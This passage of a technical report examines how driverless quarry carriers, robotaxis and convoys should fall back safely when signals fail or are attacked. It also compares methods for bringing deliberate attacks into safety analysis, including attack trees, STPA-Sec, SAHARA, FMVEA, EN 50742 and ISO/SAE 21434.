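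The other stoppage began on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and mobile networks (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Waymo's driverless taxis blocked streets. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. A city official later complained that police and rescue workers had to move the cars themselves (Gioino, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, 2026).

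Asking a person for help works well when one machine needs it, but when several stop at once, they have to wait their turn. If eight carriers stop together in a quarry and the operator takes three minutes to check each one, the last can restart only after 24 minutes.

### Stopping as an attacker's lever

Anyone who can trigger an automatic stop can halt a fleet, and people have deliberately stopped trains this way. In August 2023, unauthorised radio-stop signals halted 25 trains in four Polish regions in one day, according to Reuters. Police had arrested two men two days earlier over signals that stopped six trains near Bialystok. The Republic's *Poland is investigating disruptions to train traffic from unauthorized radio signals* reports that nobody was hurt. The trains had drivers, but a driverless fleet that obeys an unprotected stop command would be just as easy to halt.

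In the quarry, an attacker could jam the satellite signals so that the carriers' own safety rules make them stop. If one carrier's alarm stops all eight, the attacker has to disturb only one. Under this rule, false alarms would also interrupt work when there is no attack. If each carrier raises one false alarm per 100 hours, the fleet stops every 12.5 hours on average.

The harm may go beyond lost production. When a fleet stops, people go onto the track to recover the machines, as in the near miss in Western Australia. Repeated false stops may also tempt staff to switch off the check, which would leave the site open to a more dangerous attack.

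A site can limit this power by stopping only the carriers that an alarm concerns. It could stop the whole fleet automatically only when two independent kinds of evidence support the alarm, while letting people use the emergency stop at any time. A report from one carrier should not be enough to exclude another, because a compromised carrier could then remove carriers that are working correctly. These measures do not prevent jamming, so the carriers must also be able to drive a short distance without the jammed signal.

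### False alarms and missed attacks

Whether a response is worthwhile depends on what it costs. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the harm if the carrier ignores a real attack, and c the cost of responding to a false alarm. If the response would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × c

which means

p > c / (c + L)

Suppose L is 1,000 units. Slowing down loses 1 unit, so it is worthwhile when p is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Stopping on the track loses 50 units, because it blocks the route and someone has to go out to the carrier, so it is worthwhile only when p is above 50/1,050, or about 4.8%.

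These costs are invented and p can only be a rough estimate, but the comparison shows why a weak suspicion can justify slowing down but not stopping.

Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but takes time. In the earlier example, 2% of the fleet's 28,800 messages an hour set off false alarms. If the system acted only on three alarms in a row, and errors were independent, the number would fall from 576 to

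28,800 × 0.02³ ≈ 0.23 an hour

or about one every four hours. Dust can disturb several messages in a row, so the real number would be higher. Waiting two more seconds also lets a carrier at 20 km/h travel another 11 metres. The carrier could therefore slow down at the first alarm and stop at the third.

### Graded fallback

The table gives one possible sequence for the quarry. A carrier can skip steps if the danger is immediate, and will often take the second and third together.

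| Step | Condition | What the carrier does |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one source | One source contradicts at least two independent ones | Ignores that source, reports the conflict and carries on |
| Rely on onboard sensors | No outside source can show which position is right, but the carrier can still see its track | Steers by lidar, cameras and wheel sensors, and accepts no new missions |
| Slow down and widen gaps | The possible position error is growing, or the carrier cannot see far enough for its speed | Reduces speed until it can stop within the distance it can see |
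| Leave the group | Messages from other machines come too late or may be false, and the carrier can drive safely alone | Stops planning by their messages, still avoids the machines themselves, and drives to a stored stopping place |
| Stop | The possible error exceeds the margin, the sensors cannot see the way ahead, or somebody presses the emergency stop | Stops at once if danger is near or someone has pressed the stop, otherwise at the safest place within reach, and sets the parking brake |

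*General Collaborative Intelligence* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a research review, describes cases in which machines should go back to working alone. One is when shared data arrives too late for the decision it should inform. Another is when a compromised machine sends false data faster than the group can reject it, making the group's estimate worse than the best one a single machine could make. A third is when all the machines in a group share a blind spot. If false satellite signals have shifted all eight positions equally, however, leaving the group does not correct any of them, so the carrier must also stop using the satellite position. The review presents these cases as design principles, without tested limits that an engineer could program.

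Onboard sensors are a temporary solution because their errors accumulate. Suppose a carrier's position error grows by 1% of the distance it drives and it has a margin of two metres. It can then drive

2 m / 0.01 = 200 m

before the margin is gone, which takes 36 seconds at 20 km/h. Driving more slowly gives it more time but no more distance. The site therefore needs a beacon or a safe stopping place at least every 200 metres.

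### Widening a gap takes time

Suppose trucks drive at 25 m/s with a gap of 0.6 seconds and need 1.4 seconds when they can't rely on radio warnings. Each follower has to drop back by

(1.4 s − 0.6 s) × 25 m/s = 20 m

If it drives 2 m/s slower than the truck ahead, this takes

20 m / 2 m/s = 10 s

Slowing down and speeding up gently adds about two seconds.

A longer convoy needs more time or a larger difference in speed to spread out. In a convoy of five trucks, the last has to drop back 80 metres from the leader. If it drives 2 m/s slower than the leader, this takes 40 seconds. If every truck drives 2 m/s slower than the one ahead, it takes 10 seconds, but the last truck slows to 17 m/s (61 km/h), which may surprise the drivers behind it.

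The convoy is exposed in the meantime. With the unequal brakes of the earlier convoy example, the follower needs about 10.4 metres more than the leader to stop. If its own sensors take half a second to react, it needs a gap of

10.4 m + 25 m/s × 0.5 s = 22.9 m

and it has only 15. Slowing down helps sooner than the wider gap does. Once the follower has slowed to 23 m/s, it needs only about 12.3 metres. With sensors that take a full second, it would still need almost 24 metres at the lower speed and would remain exposed for more than five seconds.

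An attacker who blocks the link just as the leader brakes leaves no time for any of this, so the margin has to exist before the attack. In this example, trucks that always kept 23 metres apart, a gap of about 0.9 seconds, could lose the link at that moment without crashing. They would probably give up some of the fuel saving that makes close convoys attractive.

### Starting again

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that the rules for road vehicles require a minimal risk manoeuvre but lack detail on how to end the standstill that follows. They propose a health check, after which the vehicle stays put, rejoins traffic or "limps" to another place. They think a vehicle could do some of this without human help, but that outside assistance appears indispensable at least in the early years.

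In the quarry, a carrier should restart only when something independent of the satellites, such as a marker at a known place, confirms its position. The return of a signal is not enough, because an attacker can jam a receiver and then send a counterfeit signal while the receiver searches for the real one. The carrier's clock and mission must also match trusted records, and staff must have accounted for everyone on the track. Restarting one carrier at a time and at low speed is safer, since both Australian incidents described earlier happened when driverless trucks started moving again after a communication failure.

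Apollo Go's return to Wuhan was similarly gradual. The service was available again in three districts by 3 August 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Industry observers quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) described a limited trial on roads away from the busy centre. The cause of the stoppage has not been published, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company has removed it. The stoppage also affected other companies, because China suspended new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide a few weeks later. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the authorities were issuing permits again by July.

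### What the law requires when a connection fails

Under section 1.2.6 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, neither the loss of a network connection nor its return may lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must not start unexpectedly, and it must still carry out a stop command already given. For machines under wireless control, section 1.2.1 also requires that a failed or faulty connection not lead to a hazardous situation. Neither section distinguishes between a connection lost because of a broken mast and one lost because of a jammer. Neither requires an immediate stop, so a carrier that drives safely to a stopping place could comply.

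Other provisions are stricter. Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically and immediately if they receive no validation signal within a specified time. For autonomous mobile machines, section 3.2.4 requires, "where relevant", a supervisory function that lets a person monitor the machine from a distance and stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. If this function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

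Read literally, that last rule lets a jammer halt every carrier, however good its onboard sensors are. The text is unclear on whether a brief interruption makes the function inactive, and on whether driving to a stopping place counts as operating. Allowing a short drive to safety would fit section 1.2.6 better, because a sudden halt can be hazardous.

Under section 1.2.4.4, when machines work together, their stop controls, including emergency stops, must also be able to stop related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous. The crusher's conveyor is an example, since it could go on pouring rock onto a carrier standing under it. But section 3.3.3 excludes the travelling function from all of section 1.2.4. The rule therefore covers the conveyor but does not by itself seem to require one button that stops all eight carriers from driving. The quarry's emergency stop did this, and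 a manufacturer's risk assessment may well require it.

China is taking a different approach for road vehicles. Its first mandatory standard for highly automated driving was published on 30 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. 凤凰网科技 reports that the June draft required a vehicle to control itself sensibly when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and TechNode confirms that the final text covers remote assistance. The difference from the European rule makes some sense, because stopping is usually less dangerous in a closed quarry than on an urban expressway.

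### When security and safety measures conflict

The Machinery Regulation requires a remote-controlled machine to stop immediately when it receives a stop signal, but to respond only to signals from the intended control units. Checking who sent the signal delays the stop. If the check takes 0.3 seconds, a carrier at 20 km/h travels another 1.7 metres before it brakes. No publicly documented accident seems to have resulted from such a delay, so it is hard to say how serious the problem is in practice.

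One solution is to brake as soon as the command arrives and check whether it is genuine while braking. If the carrier slows by 2 m/s every second, a forged command reduces its speed by only 0.6 m/s before the command fails the check and the carrier speeds up again. An attacker who kept sending forgeries could still keep the fleet moving very slowly, and this method would be risky in a close convoy.

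Designers can also make a carrier move only while it keeps receiving signed permission. Pressing the emergency button ends the permission, and the carrier stops without having to check anything. If permission expires after half a second, a carrier moving at 20 km/h may travel 2.8 metres before it starts braking. This design prevents forged stop commands but makes jamming more effective at halting the carrier, so the designer accepts more interruptions in return for an emergency stop that jamming cannot block.

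Excluding a compromised machine causes another conflict. For security, the others should reject its messages, but the machine is still on the track. If traffic management deletes it along with its messages, the stretch looks free and another carrier may drive into the machine. The server should instead close a zone around the last confirmed position and keep enlarging it to cover the distance the machine could have travelled since, until somebody locates the machine. At 20 km/h, the zone would have to extend 56 metres along the track in each direction after 10 seconds.

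If the fleet server locks an account after several wrong passwords, an attacker can lock out the site operator by entering wrong ones on purpose. The operator should therefore be able to stop the carriers with a physical button that needs no login.

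## How are intentional threats brought into a safety analysis?

To decide where that button should go and what it must not depend on, the site's engineers need to know which attacks could cause an accident and which safeguards each attack would defeat. For faults, they already list the hazards, work out what could cause each one and judge whether the safeguards are good enough. They can include attackers by extending that analysis or by linking it to a separate security analysis. The methods are easiest to compare on a single hazard, in this case a head-on collision between two carriers on the narrow stretch.

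### Joining an attack tree to a fault tree

A fault tree breaks a hazard down into possible causes. Causes under an AND gate must all occur, while any one cause under an OR gate is enough. An attack tree has the same form but breaks an attacker's goal down into ways of reaching it. Lisova and colleagues combined the two kinds of tree for the quarry, using an attack on the carriers' clocks as their example.

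They first built a threat model with five parts.

| Part | Content for the quarry |
|---|---|
| Use case | The site, its machines and how they work together |
| Assets | What needs protection, here clock synchronisation |
| Adversary | Someone who may know the system's design and the protocols that set the clocks |
| Goals | Hijacking, disruption or eavesdropping, here disruption |
| Vulnerabilities | Communication by satellite, mobile network and short-range radio |

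They derived one threat from this model, in which an attacker disrupts the clocks for long enough to reach the goal and nobody detects it before the consequences appear. The site can therefore defeat the attack by preventing the disruption or detecting it in time. This threat is the root of the attack tree, whose branches could include delaying messages at a network switch, falsifying satellite time and running malicious software on a carrier.

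The fault tree starts from the collision. The carriers collide because the control unit has wrong positions for them, and one possible reason is that a carrier cannot use the radio channel at the right time. A traditional tree would attribute that to a random hardware failure, a random software failure, or the environment, such as a sudden drop in temperature that upsets a clock. Lisova and colleagues add a fourth cause, an undetected malicious disruption of the clocks, which is also the root of the attack tree. Every attack in that tree therefore becomes a possible cause of the collision.

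Lisova and colleagues then extended the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. An earlier version by Troubitsyna has three goals: the control software must have a correct picture of what it controls, its logic must be correct, and the system must carry out its commands correctly. The extended version adds a fourth goal, that the communications are acceptably secured. This goal is supported by measures against malicious disruption, including clock protection and access control, and by the ability to detect a breach that gets through, so that the machines can start switching to a safe state.

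This is only the outline of a safety case, without test results or limits. If a clock error took 30 seconds to become dangerous, for example, the site would need evidence that the monitor raises the alarm and the carriers stop within that time. The outline also covers only clock errors. A carrier can meet the clock goal and still cause the collision by reporting a false satellite-derived position, so false positions need their own branch of the safety case.

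### Combinations of faults and attacks

The joined tree also shows the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the collision. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that gives faults a probability and attacks a rating. A cut set that contains both gets a pair of values.

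Suppose the carriers collide only if the server lets both into the stretch and their obstacle detection fails to stop them in time. Three of the possible cut sets are:

| Why both carriers enter | Why they do not stop | What the analyst can give |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty receiver reports a wrong position | Dust blinds the lidar | A probability |
| An attacker falsifies the satellite position | Dust blinds the lidar | A rating for the attack and a probability for the dust |
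| An intruder sends false missions | The intruder disables obstacle detection | A rating |

In the second row, the probability of dust is misleading. If dust blinds the lidar 1% of the time, a receiver fault will usually happen while the lidar is working. But an attacker can wait for dust, so the analyst should assume it is present during an attack.

The third row requires two separate attacks unless the fleet server also distributes the carriers' software. In that case, someone who takes over the server can carry out both, and the cut set shrinks to a single event. Chockalingam and colleagues point out that a cut set with one event is a single point of failure, which designers should avoid. The site could avoid this one by having the carriers accept obstacle-detection software only if it is signed with a key kept off the server.

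### Starting with the commands

STPA-Sec, which Young and Leveson published in 2013, starts with the commands that control the system instead of with failures or attackers. Lisova and colleagues list its four steps, which an analyst could apply to the collision as follows:

1. Establish what the system is for, which losses are unacceptable and who controls what. The site operator supervises the fleet server, the server commands the carriers, and the carriers report back.
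2. Identify the commands that can be dangerous. "Enter the stretch" is dangerous if another carrier is there, and "stop" is dangerous if it arrives late or not at all.
3. Turn these into constraints. For example, the server must not let a carrier in until a sensor beside the track confirms that the stretch is empty.
4. Look for scenarios that violate the constraints, such as a falsified position, a delayed report or an intruder on the server.

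This approach is good at finding accidents in which nothing has failed. Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, describe this as an advantage of STPA, the safety method behind STPA-Sec. In the quarry, the server can calculate correctly from genuine messages and still send two carriers towards each other. An analyst who looks only for broken parts could miss that. The constraint in step 3 also stays valid if someone finds a new way to falsify positions.

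But the method produces scenarios without ranking them, and Lisova and colleagues note that it does not lead to specific countermeasures. The result also depends on the diagram of who controls what. If the analyst leaves out the reference station because it sends no commands, they may miss an attack that shifts every carrier's position.

### Rating threats one by one

SAHARA (security-aware hazard analysis and risk assessment) is a method from the car industry. In *SAHARA*, Macher, Sporer and colleagues (2015) combined the hazard analysis of ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, with a security checklist called STRIDE. STRIDE stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

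The analyst first does the hazard analysis in the usual way, giving each hazard a grade, a safety goal and a safe state. For the collision, the goal could be that two carriers never enter the stretch from opposite ends. The analyst then goes through the checklist and rates each threat by the resources required, the know-how required and its criticality. These three ratings determine a security level, which helps the designer decide how many countermeasures to add. Chockalingam and colleagues explain that threats with a criticality above 2 may violate a safety goal, so they also go into the safety analysis.

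Safety engineers choose which threats to include in the safety analysis by criticality alone. Jamming takes much less skill than breaking into the fleet server, but if both could lead to a collision, the engineers have to consider both. This is sensible because a difficult attack can become easy once somebody publishes the method.

However, an analyst who rates threats separately can miss the early steps of an attack. Dobaj, Ekert and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis, Risk Assessment and Design Patterns*, describe an attack that researchers carried out on a production car. The researchers first listened to messages inside a car of the same model to learn the message format. They then took over the target car's internet gateway and sent the steering unit a false speed of less than 5 km/h, so that it accepted parking commands while the car was moving fast. The listening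 endangered nobody, but the attack depended on it. Copying the format of the quarry's missions doesn't violate a safety goal either, so an analyst could easily give that threat a low criticality and drop it.

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list in a table how each component can fail and what would follow. FMVEA adds threats and vulnerabilities to the same table. For a carrier's satellite receiver, "no position" could be a failure mode and "plausible but false position" a threat mode. The false position would cause the server to wrongly treat the stretch as free.

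The analyst then calculates a risk number. According to Chockalingam and colleagues, the attack probability is the sum of four ratings: the attacker's motivation, the attacker's capabilities, how reachable the system is and how unusual it is. Suppose that each rating runs from 1 to 3, with more for a common system than for an unusual one, and that falsifying the satellite position gets 2, 2, 3 and 2. With a severity of 4, the risk number is

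4 × (2 + 2 + 3 + 2) = 36

The method requires the analyst to examine every component, including unremarkable ones such as the display in the loader's cab. It is weaker at finding dangers that arise from how components are connected. For example, the position and the clock would probably have separate rows in the table, and those rows might not show that both depend on the same satellite signal.

### The new European standard for machinery

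EN 50742 is meant to give manufacturers a way to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements on corruption and malicious attempts. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* describes three stages.

The manufacturer first identifies the critical assets, which are those where interference would directly affect safety. For the collision, these include the software that keeps carriers apart, the position reports, the stop command and the obstacle detection. The manufacturer then carries out a threat analysis of how somebody could reach those assets. An annex gives tables for rating the machine's exposure, the attacker's capabilities and the time available for an attack, which together determine the attack potential. Finally, the manufacturer assigns each safety function a safety-related security level. Level 0 is for completely isolated networks, and level 3 is for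 significant or critical attack potential. The function that keeps the carriers apart cannot be level 0 because it relies on radio.

Manufacturers can choose between two approaches. Approach A has its own requirements for machine builders who do not use the industrial security standard IEC 62443. Approach B lets those who already follow IEC 62443 build on their existing work. A small carrier manufacturer would probably choose A, and a large supplier of control systems would probably choose B.

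A quarry that buys from both would then have to compare two kinds of level. IEC 62443 grades protection in seven areas, so a level can be a list of seven numbers. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a paper on risk assessment in IT security, gives the example (3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 3, 1). The 3s are for authentication, control of what users may do, system integrity and timely response to incidents, and the 1s are for confidentiality, restriction of data flow and availability. These levels could suit a carrier that can safely stop when it loses contact, but not a close convoy, which needs its messages to keep arriving.

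CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering, based the standard on a debatable premise. The introduction to the December draft, *Safety of machinery* (2025), states that "vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards". This resembles Redmond's argument that linking systems creates no new kinds of accident. The premise keeps the work manageable because the manufacturer can start from the existing list of hazards, but it works only if that list is complete. If an engineer left out "all eight carriers start moving at once" because no plausible fault would cause it, they would never ask whether an attacker could.

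The standard's examples may not help with this. IBF Solutions mentions a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane, neither of which is a fleet of cooperating machines. More examples are being prepared for later versions.

National standards bodies were voting on the final draft in early October 2026, and no notice of publication appears to have been issued since, so details from the 2025 draft may have changed. Older machinery standards will not be a full substitute. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a report from the European construction equipment industry, explains that the European Commission is checking existing standards against the new requirements, including those on cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour, and will recognise standards that fall short only with restrictions.

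### How the road vehicle standards fit together

If the carriers were road vehicles, their manufacturer would use ISO 26262 for faults and ISO/SAE 21434 for attacks. The hazard analysis under ISO 26262 would produce the safety goal of keeping the carriers apart. The security team would then define the item, list its assets and describe how an attacker could compromise them and what damage would follow. In their study of a steering unit, Dobaj and colleagues treat the steering command from the driver-assistance computer as one asset. Under the STRIDE checklist, this command faces three threats: tampering, information disclosure and denial of service.

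The security team rates the damage an attack could do to safety, finances, operation and privacy. The hazard analysis is most useful for the safety rating, because it already shows how badly a collision could hurt people. The team also rates how feasible the attack is. In the scheme that *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) takes from the standard, serious impact and high feasibility give the highest risk level, 5. Serious impact with low feasibility gives 3, as does moderate impact with high feasibility. A difficult attack that could cause a fatal collision would therefore get the same risk level as an easy one that does moderate damage.

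Information about attacks also has to go back to the safety engineers so that they can add the attacks to their list of hazard causes and test the safeguards. *SaSeVAL* (2021) describes a method for this. The engineers take a safety goal, select matching threats from a library and describe how each could violate the goal. The description contains no code, so they can write it before the software exists. For the quarry, they might describe an attacker changing carrier A's reported position to the passing place while the carrier is still on the narrow stretch. The system passes the test if the server still keeps carrier B off that stretch.

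Under ISO 26262, a hazard gets a lower grade if the dangerous situation rarely arises. This rule does not carry over well to attacks, because an attacker can wait for the situation to arise. If two carriers seldom approach the stretch together, the collision may get a low grade for faults and still deserve strong protection against attackers.

ISO/SAE 21434 leaves much of the risk rating to its users. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) notes that the standard specifies what to do but not how, and does not explain exactly what the different values mean. Dobaj and colleagues used the HEAVENS method for the ratings and mentioned SAHARA as an alternative. Two manufacturers could therefore follow the same standard and reach different risk levels for the same attack.

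### One analysis or two?

Lisova and colleagues argue that it is no longer enough to analyse safety and security independently. According to Čaušević, Eames and Moffett accepted a definition of safety or security that includes both in 1999, but thought it inappropriate to unify the analysis techniques, because each examines one property in detail and merging them could involve compromises that leave some threats and risks unforeseen.

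The attack on the car's steering supports them, because a security specialist would take the early listening seriously, while a joint team that considered only injuries might not. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that security engineers also protect processes and reputation. With a single severity scale, the quarry's team would therefore have to compare a crushed fitter with stolen production figures.

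Separate safety and security teams may also overlook conflicts between their requirements if neither team reviews the other's work. For example, checking a message's signature could delay an emergency stop.

Gleirscher and colleagues describe an intermediate approach called the Safety-Security Assurance Framework. The teams work separately but agree in advance when to meet, what information each will bring and which conflicts they must settle. For the collision, the safety team could first describe the hazard and its safeguards to the security team. The security team would then identify attacks that defeat those safeguards, and both teams would have to approve any new measure.

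The technical report IEC TR 63069 recommends another division of work, in which the security team creates a protected perimeter and the safety team does its analysis inside it. This may suit a control room, but it suits the quarry less well because the carriers' satellite receivers accept signals from outside any perimeter, so the safety team can't assume that the positions are genuine.

The two sides differ less in practice than they seem to. Lisova and colleagues call for a single process but keep the attack tree and the fault tree separate, joining them at one event. In five of the seven methods that Chockalingam and colleagues reviewed, analysts assess safety and security separately and in a set order. The other two, FMVEA and CHASSIS, have no fixed order. Separate techniques with a shared list of hazards seem the better choice for the quarry, as long as the security team can add to the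 list. Otherwise, the safety engineers may never learn of a hazard that only an attacker could cause.

### Probabilities or ratings?

Safety engineers would like a probability for each attack so that they can combine it with the probabilities of faults, and some methods provide one. In the extended fault tree method described by Chockalingam and colleagues, the analyst calculates the probability of the hazard from faults and attacks together. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) describes a framework in which the analyst assesses the attackers' resources, follows the possible chains of events and expresses the uncertainties as probabilities. Such a probability is a measure of how strongly the analyst believes that something will happen, and it does not have to come from a record of past attacks.

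CENELEC's draft rejects part of this, stating that the probability that someone will use a vulnerability maliciously "cannot be predicted" and that the risk can be assessed only by its impact on functional safety. Yet IBF Solutions describes a stage in which the manufacturer assesses how likely an attack is to succeed. The two are compatible if the draft means that nobody can predict whether someone will attempt an attack, since a manufacturer can still judge how hard it would be for one to succeed. IBF Solutions does not clearly separate the likelihood of an attempt from the likelihood of success when it describes level 3 as covering a "highly probable or almost guaranteed attack".

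Ratings can mislead as well, particularly when analysts multiply them. In the FMVEA example, falsifying the satellite position scored 36. An attack that only halts production, with a severity of 3 and the highest possible sum of 12, also scores

3 × 12 = 36

But the severity numbers show only an order. If the team had labelled the four grades 1, 2, 5 and 10 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the order would be the same, but the scores would be

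10 × 9 = 90 and 5 × 12 = 60

The two attacks would no longer rank equally, although nothing about them has changed.

*Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* concludes that engineers should avoid calculating IT security risks, and finds systematic flaws in the approach proposed in one part of IEC 62443. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017) reaches the same conclusion in much the same words, so the two papers count as one opinion. Both would keep risk matrices, tables that assign a risk level to each combination of ratings, because they are widely used. The railway paper uses the matrix as a check. Engineers first set the level of protection that safety requires, then look up each threat in the matrix. If a threat is still rated high-risk, either they misjudged the level or the threat endangers something other than safety and calls for additional security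 requirements.

A matrix avoids the multiplication, but someone still has to choose the ratings. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* warns that judging a whole attack tree at once is often unreliable. Its tool, DefenseWeaver, rates each step of an attack and then combines the ratings.

The dispute matters less if the analyst separates the chance of an attack from what happens once there is one. Suppose experts put the chance of a false-position attack on the quarry within a year somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and tests suggest that 30% of such attacks would end in a collision. The yearly chance of a collision is then between

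0.0001 × 0.3 = 0.00003 and 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003

That range is too wide to add to a fault rate. But if beacons along the track cut the 30% to 3%, they reduce the risk tenfold at both ends of the range. The site can therefore compare beacons with another defence against the same attack without knowing how likely the attack is. It still needs a rough idea of the likelihood to decide whether either defence is worth the money. It should also expect the real benefit to be smaller, because an attacker who learns about the beacons may attack in another way.

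### When the machines come from several makers

Every analysis needs a boundary and someone responsible for what lies inside it. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* lists what an engineer should write down before the analysis begins: the item's boundary, functions, preliminary architecture and security assumptions, such as that messages arrive encrypted.

In a fleet, responsibility is most easily overlooked in the assumptions behind each safety analysis. The carriers' maker may assume that the fleet server sends only checked missions, while the server's maker assumes that each carrier rejects dangerous ones. A false mission can still get through even if both analyses are correct given their assumptions, so someone has to compare the two lists of assumptions.

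For cars, the vehicle manufacturer is the natural choice to own the list of hazards and the upper part of the fault tree, since it brings the parts together. Even there, Dobaj and colleagues report that only a limited number of companies, those that develop gateway servers, work closely with vehicle manufacturers on the electronic architecture. Most other suppliers deliver a function, such as steering, that has to fit into it. A quarry with machines from three makers has no such manufacturer unless one company takes on the role. The company that combines the machines is best placed to do so, and under the Machinery Regulation it may be the manufacturer of the whole system anyway. Each supplier would then provide the branches of the fault tree for its own machine.

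A supplier may know of a weakness long before the quarry does, so the supplier contracts should give the company a right to hear about new vulnerabilities, to receive patches and to see the assumptions behind each supplier's analysis. EN 50742 will not cover everything, since CENELEC's draft does not address the user's role or apply to machinery installed before its publication.

The analysis also goes out of date. *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* (Hamad and Steinhorst, 2023) points out that engineers mostly assess risk during design, with the information they have then, so an attack that appears later can make the results wrong. Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw in the carriers' radios that lets an outsider delay messages. The analyst finds that attack in the tree, raises its feasibility rating and follows the branches upward to every hazard it can cause. If one of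 them is the collision, the site can allow only one carrier at a time on the narrow stretch until a patch is ready.

A vulnerability may remain unpatched for some time after it is discovered. Hamad and Steinhorst note that responding to a security incident can take days or weeks, even when the component is critical, and that simple devices often cannot receive updates by radio. They also cite the Stuxnet and WannaCry attacks, which exploited vulnerabilities for which patches existed but many users had not installed them. The analysis should therefore include a temporary measure for each important safeguard that might fail before a vulnerability is patched.

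A new machine also needs a new analysis, even if its maker has analysed it thoroughly. A ninth carrier from another manufacturer might not be able to sign its messages. If the server makes an exception for it, an outsider can pose as that carrier and report that the narrow stretch is free. Hamad and Steinhorst warn more generally that some machines may have security levels that others do not accept, and that older equipment makes agreement harder. The company should set the minimum security level before the carrier arrives, then analyse the carrier's links and how it joins the fleet.

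Hamad and Steinhorst go further and propose that the machines assess risk themselves while they work. A false satellite position matters little while a carrier is charging but a great deal on the narrow stretch, and an assessment made at design time may not reflect the difference. Such a system could respond much faster than a team of analysts, but it would also be another piece of safety-related software that an attacker could try to deceive.

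### Which method works best?

There is little evidence on which method finds the most dangerous attacks. Chockalingam and colleagues compared the steps, origins and uses of seven methods. Developers or users had applied each method to at least one real case or example, with four methods used in transport, two in power and utilities, and one in the chemical industry. The cases differed, so the results do not show which method would have found more attacks. Only one of the seven methods also covers deciding which risks are acceptable.

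No published study appears to have applied STPA-Sec, SAHARA, FMVEA and joined trees to the same real fleet. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* compares several approaches on the same use case, but they assess security risk in cars, not hazards in a fleet. Čaušević noted a lack of industrial case studies in 2017, and in 2020 Gleirscher and colleagues still found little information about how such methods work in practice.

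A fair comparison of the methods would need several teams for each one. Gleirscher and colleagues warn that structured risk analysis relies so heavily on expert opinion that the outcome is only as good as the analyst. With one team per method, a difference in results might reflect the people more than the method.

Past attacks could provide the test cases. Chockalingam and colleagues mention one in Lodz, Poland, that derailed four trams and injured 12 people. Researchers could give teams a description of such a system as it was before the attack, without telling them what happened, and count how many teams identify the route the attacker took.
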